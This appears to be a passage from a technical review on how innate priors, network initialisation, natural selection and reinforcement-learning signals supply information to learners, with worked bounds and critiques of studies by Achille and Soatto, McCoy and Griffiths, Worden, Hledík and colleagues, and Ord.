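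For a rule of 1,000 bits, an error rate of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, the bound gives (693.1 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 69,800 examples. If 900 of the 1,000 bits are innate, the learner has only 2^100 rules to choose from, and about 7,400 examples are enough. Each innate bit saves about 69 examples at an error rate of 1%, but only about 7 at an error rate of 10%. The innate bits also have to be correct, because if one of the 900 is wrong, the right rule isn't among the 2^100 and the learner can't find it with any amount of data. A learner that gives the other rules a small weight, instead of excluding them, can recover but needs more examples.

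These numbers of examples are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the bad rules are hard to rule out because they are only just bad. Suppose instead that each case is a string of 1,000 binary digits, and the rule is whether a particular subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. There are 2^1,000 such rules, but any two of them disagree on half of all strings, so each example has a one-half chance of ruling out a given wrong rule. With this probability, the same calculation shows that 1,007 examples are enough to identify the rule with 99% probability.

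The bound is even looser for large networks. Shuvaev and colleagues' digit-recognising network has 636,010 parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the bound for a 2% error rate is about 350 million images, but networks of this kind reach that error rate with MNIST's 60,000 training images.

There is also a lower limit on the number of examples needed. A series of m yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^m ways, so it can distinguish at most 2^m rules. Identifying one of 2^K rules with certainty therefore takes at least K answers, though finding a rule that is roughly right may take fewer. In the binary-string example, 900 innate bits would reduce the number of examples from 1,007 to 107, exactly one fewer per bit.

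### Why a learner needs a bias but not a large one

The Occam bound is useful only when the right rule has a short description, and most rules don't. Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, introduced in the first section, follows from counting the possible rules. Three binary digits make eight possible cases, and there are 2^8, or 256, ways to label these cases "yes" or "no". After a learner has seen six labels, there are four possible ways to fill in the last two. The next case is "yes" in two of them and "no" in the other two. Averaged over all 256 labellings, every learner therefore labels half of the unseen cases correctly. The same is true for any number of digits.

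With 20 binary digits there are 1,048,576 cases. A typical labelling takes about as many bits to describe as the full table of labels, so a learner would have to see nearly the whole table. For a rule that can be described in 100 bits, the Occam bound shows that 7,400 examples, or 0.7% of the table, are enough for an error rate of 1%. The learner needs only a preference for rules that are short in some ordinary programming language. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out learning without any bias, but a short, general bias can be enough when data are as compressible as Goldblum and colleagues found real data to be.

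### What an ideal learner gains from a head start

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, worked out how well a learner could predict if it had a general preference for simplicity and unlimited computing power. His ideal predictor considers every program that could be generating the data and weights each by 2^(−length). Its loss at each step is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next, so a probability of 1/8 means a loss of three bits.

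Suppose that the shortest program for the true source of the data has K bits. That program has a weight of about 2^(−K) in the mixture, so for any data x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x)

where M(x) is the probability that the ideal predictor gives to the data and μ(x) is the probability according to the true source. Taking logarithms,

total loss of the predictor ≤ total loss of someone who knows the source + K

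The total excess loss is at most about K bits, even if the data continue forever. For a source with K = 1,000, it averages at most about 0.001 bits per symbol over the first million symbols.

The same argument limits how much innate knowledge can help an ideal predictor. An ideal predictor that inherits nothing already has among its programs a predictor that inherits G bits, because G bits and a fixed overhead are enough to specify it. Inheriting G bits therefore reduces total loss by at most about G bits.

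The human genome could thus save such a learner at most 6.4×10⁹ bits. That averages a tenth of a bit per token over 64 billion tokens of text, and less than a thousandth of a bit over 10 trillion. If language models were ideal learners, their lack of a genome would be a poor explanation for why they need trillions of tokens. But neither language models nor animals are ideal learners. Solomonoff's predictor would have to run every possible program, including programs that never stop, so no computer can calculate its predictions exactly.

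### Why a short hint can save real learners so much

Real learners don't have time to search all programs. Suppose the right program is 100 bits long, and a learner can recognise it and test a billion billion programs a second. Trying all 2^100 candidates would take about 40,000 years. If someone supplies 60 of the bits, 2^40 candidates remain, and the search takes about a microsecond. The same 60 bits would reduce the loss of Solomonoff's predictor by only about 60 bits.

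When a learner has to act to test a guess, a longer search takes more experience. Imagine that one of 2^20 possible sequences of movements opens a nut. An animal that tries them one by one needs about 520,000 attempts on average, but only about 500 if ten of the 20 bits that specify the sequence are innate. This is consistent with Solomonoff's limit, because each failure rules out only one sequence in a million and so supplies very little information. An ideal predictor would lose no more than about 20 bits in total when forecasting all the failures and the final success.

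Neural networks adjust weights step by step instead of searching through programs, but they can still waste data if they have to learn each weight separately. For example, a layer that turns a 32×32-pixel image into another grid of the same size has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million, if every input connects to every output. A convolutional layer connects each output only to the 3×3 patch of inputs around it, which leaves about 9,000 weights, and uses the same filter everywhere, which leaves nine. An engineer can specify this design in a few lines of code.

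The Occam bound gives a rough estimate of how much data those lines save. The table below allows 8 bits for each weight and a generous 1,000 bits for the design.

| What the learner has to find | Bits | Examples that suffice for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| A million separate weights | 8.4 million | 580 million |
| The idea of a shared filter, then its nine weights | 1,072 | 75,000 |
| Nine weights, with the shared filter built in | 72 | 5,500 |

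An ideal learner without the design would be in the middle row, because a shared filter is among the short programs it considers. Building in the design would save it about 70,000 examples. It would save hundreds of millions for a learner that can only adjust each weight separately. Ordinary networks need far fewer examples than the top row shows, so the true ratio is smaller. The saving can still be far larger than one would expect from the length of the code.

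Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, suggests that an agent can learn a set of goals efficiently only if it starts with certain information about its environment, and that an agent without this information can acquire it only by slow evolutionary search. In his example, an agent with the right 400 million bits learns in 25 years what a person learns. A population of a billion agents that starts with none of those bits needs about 170 million years to evolve such a learner.

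Raj presents this as a hypothesis, without proof. The estimate assumes that every improvement requires a jump to a particular combination of 30 bits, and that reproduction is asexual. Raj places no limit on computation, which weakens his case about prediction, since Solomonoff's predictor could do without the 400 million bits and incur about 400 million bits of extra loss. The hypothesis is more plausible for learners that have little time to compute or must find a rare success by trial and error.

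### Information as time saved

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, apply the mathematics of search to language models that reason step by step before they answer. They consider tasks in which a checker can recognise a correct answer, such as proofs or programs that have to pass tests. With a checker and enough time, even a solver that has learned nothing will eventually find the answer. Achille and Soatto therefore measure the value of past data by the time it saves. They define the "proper time" of a solution as

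τ = T / ν

where T is the number of steps in the solution and ν is the probability that the model takes exactly those steps. Dividing by ν stops a lucky guess from counting as speed. Suppose that a machine has to find a secret string of n bits. If it guesses the first k bits and searches for the rest, it takes 2^(n−k) steps but succeeds with a probability of only 2^(−k), so τ is 2^n, the same as for a full search.

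If training data make the right solution 2^I times as probable, the search time τ falls by a factor of 2^I. Achille and Soatto summarise this as "information is speed". By this measure, ten useful bits in a prompt make a search about a thousand times faster.

The result nearly restates the definition, and they acknowledge that it follows by simple algebra. Its importance depends on whether τ measures the computation actually needed to find a solution. They support their definition by citing a search procedure that finds a solution after visiting at most 2τ states, but a model that just samples one answer after another isn't running that procedure and may take much longer. The result also applies only to tasks with a checker. A child who hears a few sentences has no checker to confirm a guess about grammar, so more computation can't fully replace more sentences.

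Achille and Soatto also prove that training on data from some process can speed up later tasks from the same process by at most a factor of 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. Past data can help only by providing information about the process, and there are only K bits of it. They conclude that learning is most valuable when the world is complex, and that this challenges the idea that simplicity aids learning. This challenge is weaker than it sounds because the bound still allows a speed-up of about 10^30 for a process of only 100 bits, and a learner needs less data to discover a simple process than a complex one. Further data helps less in a simple world because the learner has already found what there is to know.

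One of their numerical estimates is wrong. They assume that the information shared by two stretches of text grows as a power β of their length, with β about 0.8 for natural language. Their formula for the training data needed to get nearly the full benefit on solutions of length L is L^(1/(1−β)), which is L⁵. They give L^1.25 instead, and infer that solutions of 10,000 tokens need about 100,000 training tokens. The correct exponent gives 10^20 tokens. Their equation gives only about half of the maximum benefit in bits for 100,000 tokens. The error doesn't affect the link between information and search time, but it makes learning from text seem to need much less data than their theory implies.

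### Priors in a network's initial weights

A network's initial weights can also carry a prior. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network a preference for simple languages. They used formal languages, sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The method has an outer and an inner loop:

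1. A program makes up a language by combining building blocks such as "A followed by B" and "one or more copies". Languages with short definitions come up more often.
2. A temporary copy of the network trains on some strings from this language and then tries to predict others.
3. The method uses the copy's errors to shift the original network's initial weights slightly, so that a new copy would learn the language better.

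After 25,000 such rounds, McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 formal languages from earlier work by Yang and Piantadosi, who had built a Bayesian program that searches directly for short definitions. The network with the trained starting point learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian program, while the same network with random initial weights needed about ten times as many. Learning from the trained starting point was also faster, taking at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

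The benefit for English was much smaller. After training on 8.6 million words of speech to children, the network with the prior had a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 for one that started from random weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. As expected, the prior helped more when data were scarce. The preprint of the same title (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) reports the largest gain for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the corpus, whose perplexity was 51.2 instead of 57.4. A published comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, nevertheless argues that the simulations don't show rapid learning of English.

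It is also unclear what the initial weights contain. When McCoy and Griffiths removed repetition from the building blocks, the network did much worse on languages that require it, so the content of the training matters. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, then tested whether the preference for simplicity matters. They assembled 5,000 languages and made either the simple or the complex ones more frequent in the outer loop. Both versions helped equally. Training on a single language could help as much as training on all 5,000 if that language required something like counting, as in "ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC". A similar type of network that can't count gained nothing. Goodale and colleagues infer that the initial weights supply useful mechanisms, such as counters, but they didn't look for a counter inside the networks.

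*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the good results also depended on stopping training early. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network fitted its training strings better and new strings worse. They also objected that the original score covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. For the language in which a number of As is followed by the same number of Bs, the network got a perfect score after 1,000 examples but failed to match the number of Bs to the number of As beyond 38 As. Yang and Piantadosi's program had found the actual rule, which works for any number.

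These criticisms don't undermine the tenfold saving on short strings. They show that the starting point acts as an inductive bias, but that it differs from the simplicity prior it was meant to copy and that further training can override it.

In larger language models, researchers have looked for similar savings with "pre-pretraining", a brief first stage of training on a small, often artificial dataset. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 127 million parameters on English, erased everything tied to its vocabulary, and trained it again on other English text. After 10 million words of the second stage, its perplexity was 45% lower than a randomly initialized model's. A first stage in German lowered perplexity by 35%, and one in Turkish lowered it by 37%, so most of the benefit did not come from knowing English.

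Fittschen and colleagues traced the benefit to an induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. If "a b c" has appeared in the text, the circuit predicts "c" the next time "b" comes up. They then wrote such a circuit by hand into random weights, guided by some statistics from the trained model but without copying any of its weights. After 30 million words, the perplexities were:

| Initial weights | Perplexity |
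|---|---|
| Random | 88.4 |
| Random, with a hand-built circuit | 70.5 |
| From the model already trained on English | 70.9 |

This result roughly tests whether real learners exceed Solomonoff's limit. The gap between 88.4 and 70.5 is 0.33 bits per token. Even if the gap was that wide for only the last million of the run's roughly 42 million tokens, the circuit saved about 330,000 bits of loss. A program that writes the circuit into the weights would probably take less than 100,000 bits, so the network seems to have gained several times more than an ideal learner could have.

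The advantage was temporary, because models that started with random weights also formed induction circuits after 15 to 30 million words. After 300 million words, the model with an earlier stage of English training was less than 1% ahead. Models whose first stage had only a million words did worse than those that started with random weights, by 24% to 51% after 10 and 30 million words of the second stage.

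Some priors may last longer. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) first trained models on strings of matching brackets, which a few lines of code can generate. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 62.3 across ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of ordinary training, while a model without the first stage averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket training thus saved at least 21 billion tokens and used about 1% of the computation. This saving depends on a small difference in scores, but the bracket-trained models were ahead at every point measured in the longer runs, up to 100 billion tokens.

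Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on brackets made models better at retrieving items from far back in a text. It did not consistently improve their grammar, although earlier researchers had thought that brackets teach a model something about grammar. A first training stage that taught models to delete repeated symbols lowered their later scores by 7.2 points, over five times as much as the brackets had raised them.

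*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), however, found that the gains depended on how researchers chose the random weights for the comparison model and shrank as the amount of ordinary text increased. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, training on the same text several times worked better than any of the artificial data. Some of the reported savings may therefore reflect a weak comparison model or an inefficient use of the text.

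### The dependence on a language

All these calculations depend on the language in which the bits are counted. In a language that gave the rule for edible berries a one-bit name, the Occam bound would give only about 530 examples for an error rate of 1%, instead of 69,800. The bound would still be valid if the language was fixed before anyone looked at the examples, but whoever chose it would already have had the missing knowledge, so the choice of language is part of the prior. If they chose the language afterwards to suit the data, the bound wouldn't apply.

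Description lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, but this constant is negligible only when data are plentiful. At an error rate of 1%, a constant of 10,000 bits can add about 690,000 examples to the Occam bound. It can also multiply search time by 2^10,000. Achille and Soatto prove that any two universal solvers differ by at most a constant factor, but they accept that this factor is too large to ignore in practice.

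The relevant language for an animal or a network is the one its own machinery makes easy to use. Goodale and colleagues compare the series "ab, abab, ababab" with "ab, aabb, aaabbb". The two series have definitions of about the same length, but a learner has to count to master the second. A network that can count can therefore benefit greatly from training that is useless to one that can't.

Von der Malsburg and colleagues suggest that the way the brain wires itself happens to suit the visual world. As nerve fibres from the eye reach their targets, they sort themselves so that neighbouring points in the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain. Connections that are active together strengthen each other. Since visible surfaces are mostly continuous, a brain wired this way could represent them easily and learn about objects from few examples. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis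 and have not measured how much experience it would save.

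## How much information natural selection can put into a genome

A few hundred inherited bits can replace a lot of experience, but a population acquires them only through differences in who survives and reproduces. Since the early 1960s, biologists and computer scientists have tried to estimate how many bits selection can add per generation and how many it can protect from mutation. Their answers range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation, partly because they made different assumptions about sexual reproduction and partly because they counted different things.

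### What counts as genetic information

Many letters in a genome are there by chance, so its length doesn't show how much of it selection has shaped. *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) uses a thought experiment to measure selection's contribution. Alice is in prison and can send messages only by breeding fruit flies for many generations and then releasing them. Bob catches one fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. He may catch only one because every fly has to carry the instructions for building a fly. The length of the longest message Alice can send this way is the amount of information selection can put into a genome.

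Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, extend the idea to natural selection. Imagine running evolution many times from the same starting point, with selection and without it. For each possible outcome u, let ψ(u) be its probability with selection and φ(u) its probability without. The information due to selection is then

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u) / φ(u)]

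This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a site in the genome can hold either of two letters, which are equally likely without selection. If selection makes one of them turn up in 90% of runs, the site stores 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. If the same letter turns up every time, the site stores one bit. DNA has four letters, so fixing n sites stores 2n bits. A letter that spread by luck adds nothing, because another run would probably have produced a different one.

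The outcome u can be the mix of genotypes in the whole population, the genome of one randomly chosen individual, or a trait such as body size. The population holds at least as much information as the single genome, which holds at least as much as the trait. Any limit on the population's information therefore limits how precisely selection can specify a body or a brain.

### One bit or thousands

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) recounts the early part of the dispute. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura put the most information selection can add at one bit per generation, for a population that doubles each generation. If half of the offspring then die, selection has halved the possibilities, which is one bit. In 1995 Worden generalised this to log₂(n/2) bits for a species with n offspring per pair, so 16 offspring allow three bits. He expected a few bits per generation for a whole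 species and a small fraction of a bit for any one part of the body. He measured information by variation in observable traits, so a population split equally between blue and brown eyes gains one bit when all its members have blue eyes. He also argued that sexual reproduction does not change the limit.

Limits of this kind follow if selection alone must raise each useful variant from rare to common. A variant carried by one individual in 1,024 must double its frequency ten times to spread to the whole population, which takes ten bits. According to *Substitution load revisited* (2025), the starting frequency is also the main factor in the maximum speed of adaptation that J. B. S. Haldane calculated before Kimura.

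The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and the less fit half dies. If G is 10⁸ and all bits start out random, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000, across individuals. The fitter half are on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the next generation has about 4,000 more good bits per genome. Recombination then produces new combinations of bits, and selection can again keep the fitter half. Without recombination, offspring differ from their parents only by new mutations, and the whole population gains no more than about one bit per generation.

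MacKay's bits differ from KL bits. An extra 4,000 good bits spread over 10⁸ sites barely change the odds at any one site, and by the formula above they amount to less than half a KL bit. But the two totals converge over time. In a large enough population, all 10⁸ sites in MacKay's model would become good in about 20,000 generations, an average of 5,000 bits per generation by either count.

### The 25-megabyte estimate

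Selection also has to remove the damage that mutation does. In 2007 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much meaningful DNA a mammal can keep, in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. His argument has four steps:

1. Mammals make about one copying error per 10⁸ bases in each generation.
2. Each harmful mutation eventually costs one death or failure to breed. A milder mutation does less harm to each carrier but spreads to more carriers before selection removes it, so every meaningful base takes equal effort to protect.
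3. Mammals have roughly one bit of selection per generation, which is enough to protect about 10⁸ bases.
4. At 2 bits per base, that is 2×10⁸ bits, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, but its output didn't match. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information a population could keep rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. In an added note, Yudkowsky asked people not to cite his calculation.

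A later summary on the forum LessWrong explains the error. Even if every mutation must be removed by a death, one death can remove many mutations at once, because the individuals with the most mutations are the most likely to die. If genomes carry M harmful mutations on average and mating is random, the half of the population with fewer mutations has about √M fewer per genome than the other half. Removing the half with more mutations therefore offsets about √M new mutations per genome, so halving the mutation rate allows a genome four times as long.

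Watkins found the same relationship mathematically. In his model, a sexual population with mutation rate u can maintain about 0.11/u² bits, while an asexual population of size N can maintain only on the order of (log N)/u. At Yudkowsky's error rate, the sexual limit is about 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times the capacity of the human genome. A species could approach that limit only with a vastly longer genome and a population of over 25 million, so we can conclude little about humans from it except that mutation doesn't impose a 25-megabyte limit.

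### Worden's reply

Worden's 2022 paper defends his original limit against MacKay. He objects that MacKay never properly defined genetic information, since nobody can look at a genome and count its "good" bits. He mainly criticizes the assumption that the effects of genes on fitness add up. How a protein folds is not a sum of contributions from its parts. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes fails, so fitness is at least as interdependent as a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. Useful variants also have to arise before they can spread, and most possible variants are bad.

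Worden illustrates the slow pace with a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. It can't appear all at once, so he divides it into ten stages of four bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. At each stage about one individual in 16 has the right variant by chance, and this group takes roughly 130 generations to grow to half the population. All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, so the genome gains about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he can't think of a mechanism that would let sex speed up this spread.

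The example is slow mainly because its stages come one after another. Sex lets variants in different parts of the genome spread at the same time and end up in the same descendants, although it doesn't make any single variant spread faster. If a thousand unrelated improvements of this size were under way together, the population would gain 30 bits per generation, provided it had enough variation in fitness to drive them all. Worden's objections to additive fitness are sound for parts that must all work together, but weaker for traits such as height, which depend on thousands of small genetic effects.

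### The ceiling set by variation in fitness

Hledík and colleagues derived a limit that does not depend on how genes combine to affect fitness. It uses the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies in a population:

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

Here x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is the fitness of that genotype divided by the average. If half the population has twice the average number of offspring and the other half has none, C is one bit. If half has 10% more than average and half 10% fewer, C is only about 0.007 bits. The gain in information per generation is then at most

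ΔD ≤ k × N × (mean of C)

where N is the size of the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Without selection, every parent of the next generation is a random draw from the population. Selection makes fitter individuals likelier draws, and the KL divergence between the two ways of drawing one parent is C.
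2. A new generation requires kN independent draws, so the divergences add up to kNC.
3. The sum over all generations measures how far selection has pushed the population's whole history away from what chance would have produced.
4. Some of this influence changes only the route that the population takes and not where it ends up. The information in the final population can't exceed the total.

The factor N makes this ceiling much higher than Kimura's or Worden's, but a population gets near it only when selection at each site is weak. Consider a new variant carried by one individual in an asexual population of 100. By luck alone, it has a 1% chance of taking over. If selection lets only the carrier breed, the variant takes over at once, which stores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a selection cost of 6.6 bits. An advantage of 1% raises the variant's chance of taking over to only about 2.3%, but at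 a very low selection cost, because the variant's share still rises and falls mostly by luck. In the limit of very weak selection, a population of 100 can gain up to 100 bits of information for each bit of selection cost.

Earlier deterministic models left out this luck, so in them selection had to produce all of a variant's rise in frequency. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden arrived at such tight limits.

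### Storing a little information at many sites

Weak selection is also the most efficient way to keep information once a population has it. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each. Each site held either a beneficial or a neutral letter. Every beneficial letter multiplied fitness by 1.01, so the simulation did not use the additive fitness that Worden objected to. Offspring inherited each site at random from one of two parents, and each site mutated with probability 0.0005.

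Genomes started with about 500 beneficial letters. Once the population had settled, selection was maintaining 88 bits, about 0.088 per site, and this required only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. A site with that much information holds its beneficial letter about 67% of the time. Each site holds little information, but a random genome would almost never have so many beneficial letters. Keeping 88 sites almost always correct would store the same amount of information but, by the formula for strong selection, would require about 50 times as much selection.

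That formula gives (ln 2)/u bits for each bit of cost, because selection has to remove every mutation as it arises. At the mammalian error rate this is about 9 megabytes, not far from Yudkowsky's estimate of 25. His estimate is therefore roughly right for DNA in which every letter strongly affects fitness, but far too low where each letter has only a slight effect.

In simulations with 10,000 sites, strong selection was less efficient than it would have been if the sites were independent, because good letters often disappeared along with bad ones in the same genome. For any given amount of selection, populations without recombination kept less information than populations with it.

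### What the numbers allow for human brains

The two kinds of limit give very different totals for human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly five million years ago, which is 250,000 generations at 20 years each. At one bit per generation, selection adds 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes, over that time. If instead the breeding population stays at 10,000, k is 2, and the cost of selection is 0.01 bits (a standard deviation of about 12% in relative fitness), the ceiling is 2 × 10,000 × 0.01, or 200 bits per generation. The total is then 50 million bits, or about 6 megabytes, which is less than 1% of the genome's raw capacity.

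The actual gain must have been well below 6 megabytes, because the calculation assumes that selection is weak everywhere, never reverses direction and produces only new adaptations. In reality, much selection only preserves old ones. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a cost of 0.03 could in theory fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but say this is unlikely to have happened. Six megabytes is a maximum that a real population would struggle to approach, not an estimate of what selection did, and 31 kilobytes is no longer a credible maximum.

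Worden concludes from his limit that we share about 99% of our brain design with other primates. He allows brain design at most a tenth of a bit per generation, or 10 million bits over 100 million generations of animals. The human brain grew rapidly for only the last two million years, under 1% of that time. He counts those two million years as 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. The number should be nearer 100,000, which at his rate gives 10,000 bits. The later ceiling, on the assumptions above, is 20 million bits for the whole body, so we can't tell from the speed of selection how much of the human brain's design is new.

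Worden may still be right that the human brain is mostly a larger version of an older design, since the same wiring rules can build a bigger cortex. But even 10,000 new bits could make a large difference, as the few lines of code for a convolutional layer do in a neural network.

Worden also uses his figures against the theory, held by Noam Chomsky and others, that a single sudden change gave humans the ability to combine words into sentences without limit. He calculates that in a population of about 8,000, the probability of 24 correct new bits arising by chance in one individual is about 1 in 2,000. This objection is weak because the change would probably occur within a few thousand generations if each generation had that chance, and because Worden sets the threshold for dismissing an account at one in a billion.

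### How much of the human genome selection protects

Comparisons between species can be used to check these theories. Where mutations are harmful, selection removes them, so the DNA changes more slowly than it would by chance. The first estimates, made after biologists sequenced the mouse genome, were that selection protects 5% to 6% of human DNA. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025) infers that mutations are harmful at 9.0% to 9.2% of the bases that do not code for proteins. If the share were 9% for the whole genome, selection would protect about 290 million bases, which can hold 72 megabytes.

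The estimated share of DNA under constraint depends on which species are compared and how much evidence researchers require for each base. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023), which compares 240 mammals, estimates that about 13% of DNA is under some degree of constraint, but only 3.5% of bases pass its strict test. That 3.5% is almost exactly Yudkowsky's 10⁸ bases, but only because of where the researchers set the threshold. With a looser test, *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) finds 7.1% of bases constrained across mammals and 3.1% across primates.

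These percentages can't be converted directly into bits. As Hledík and colleagues point out, the protected regions probably hold less than 2 bits per base, because other sequences could often do the same job. Regions with no detectable selection could also hold a lot of information in total, as slight preferences at a great many sites. So 72 megabytes is neither a firm maximum nor a firm minimum for the whole genome, and much of that information concerns the rest of the body.

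### Learning as a help to selection

Natural selection needs to find less of a useful behaviour if animals can learn part of it during their lives. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated this with a problem almost impossible for selection alone. An organism has a network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. Each connection has two settings, so there are about a million combinations, and a network with 19 correct settings is no more useful than one with none.

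Each connection has its own gene, which can be right, wrong or open. An open gene leaves the setting to learning, which in this model is random guessing. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) describes the original run, which had 1,000 organisms. At the start, half of their genes were open, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. Every organism had up to 1,000 guesses. Its fitness was 20 if it was born with the correct network, nearly as high if it guessed the settings early, and 1 if it never succeeded. Offspring inherited their parents' genes, including the open ones, but not the settings their parents had learned.

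On average, only about three of the 1,000 starting organisms have no wrong genes. If one of them has ten open genes, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, which gives the organism a 62% chance of finding the solution in its lifetime. If it succeeds, it leaves many more offspring than the rest, although its genes specify only half of the solution. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close. They argue that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing a whole new organism, while using far fewer resources.

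Houghton (2024) notes in *Cooperation as well as learning*, a commentary on the experiment, that the wrong genes vanished within about 20 generations. By then the population had produced some 20,000 organisms, far fewer than a million. Without learning, the simulated population never solved the problem. Among the learners, about 45% of the genes remained open, because an organism with only a few open genes guesses the rest so quickly that it gains little from being born with them. Measured against the starting proportions, this mixture of right and open genes contains about 11 bits of information, compared with 40 if all 20 genes were right.

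Fontanari and Santos point out that these results show only that selection favours the ability to learn. The Baldwin effect itself also requires right genes to replace the open ones. They ran the simulation many more times and followed each run until every organism had the same genes or the correct set could no longer spread to all of them. With learning, all 20 right genes spread to every organism in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that the chance of this without learning is about 9 in 100 million. Learning helped less when organisms were allowed too many guesses, because those with open genes then did almost as well as those born with the solution.

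Houghton obtained a similar effect from cooperation. His version has no open genes, but a group of four organisms succeeds if, for each connection, at least one member has the right gene. The average number of right genes rose quickly to 16 out of 20 and then more slowly, because groups at that level already succeed 97% of the time.

Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme problem, and they accept that the Baldwin effect matters little where selection can improve a trait in small steps. Their model requires an organism to recognise the correct network when it finds it. Genes must therefore supply a test of success, such as the innate rewards in Byrnes's model, before learning can guide selection towards the rest.

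## How much information one trial or one token supplies

The organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation learned only whether a guess had worked. Companies often use the same kind of signal to train language models to reason. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the attempt more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong. This kind of reinforcement learning supplies far fewer bits than pretraining, but it can improve a model quickly, mainly because of what the model learned in pretraining.

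### Bits in a result and bits in a token

Learning that an event of probability p has happened supplies −log₂ p bits. If a learner succeeds at a task with probability p, one trial therefore supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
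| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |

A rare success supplies a lot of information, but the many failures supply almost none. The averages are also upper limits, because the result may be due to luck and the learner may use it poorly.

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token and then sees the actual one. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gets 16.6 bits from each token. If it instead had to guess the token and learned only whether the guess was right, each guess would supply about 0.00018 bits, and the model would need about 300,000 guesses at the same position in the text for a 95% chance of being right at least once. Even after a thousandfold improvement, to a success rate of 1%, a guess would supply only 0.08 bits. Most of the improvement from an untrained model to a competent one would have to happen while each guess supplied almost no information.

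Seeing the actual token supplies, on average, at least as much information as hearing whether a guess was right, because anyone who sees the token also knows whether the guess was correct. For example, if a model correctly gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the actual token supplies 1.49 bits on average. Picking one of the three with those probabilities and hearing only "right" or "wrong" supplies 0.91 bits on average. Comparing H(p) with −log₂ p, the information in a correct token to which the model gave probability p, would make trials seem more informative than tokens whenever p is above 50%. That comparison is misleading because H(p) is an average over outcomes, while −log₂ p is the information from one particular outcome.

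### One bit in ten thousand tokens

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information each token supplies in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. For pretraining, he allows 16 bits per token at the start, about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and about 3 for most of the run. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. Reinforcement learning supplies only one result per answer, so an answer of more than 10,000 tokens yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an agent generates a million tokens on a long software task, which would yield less than a millionth of a bit per token.

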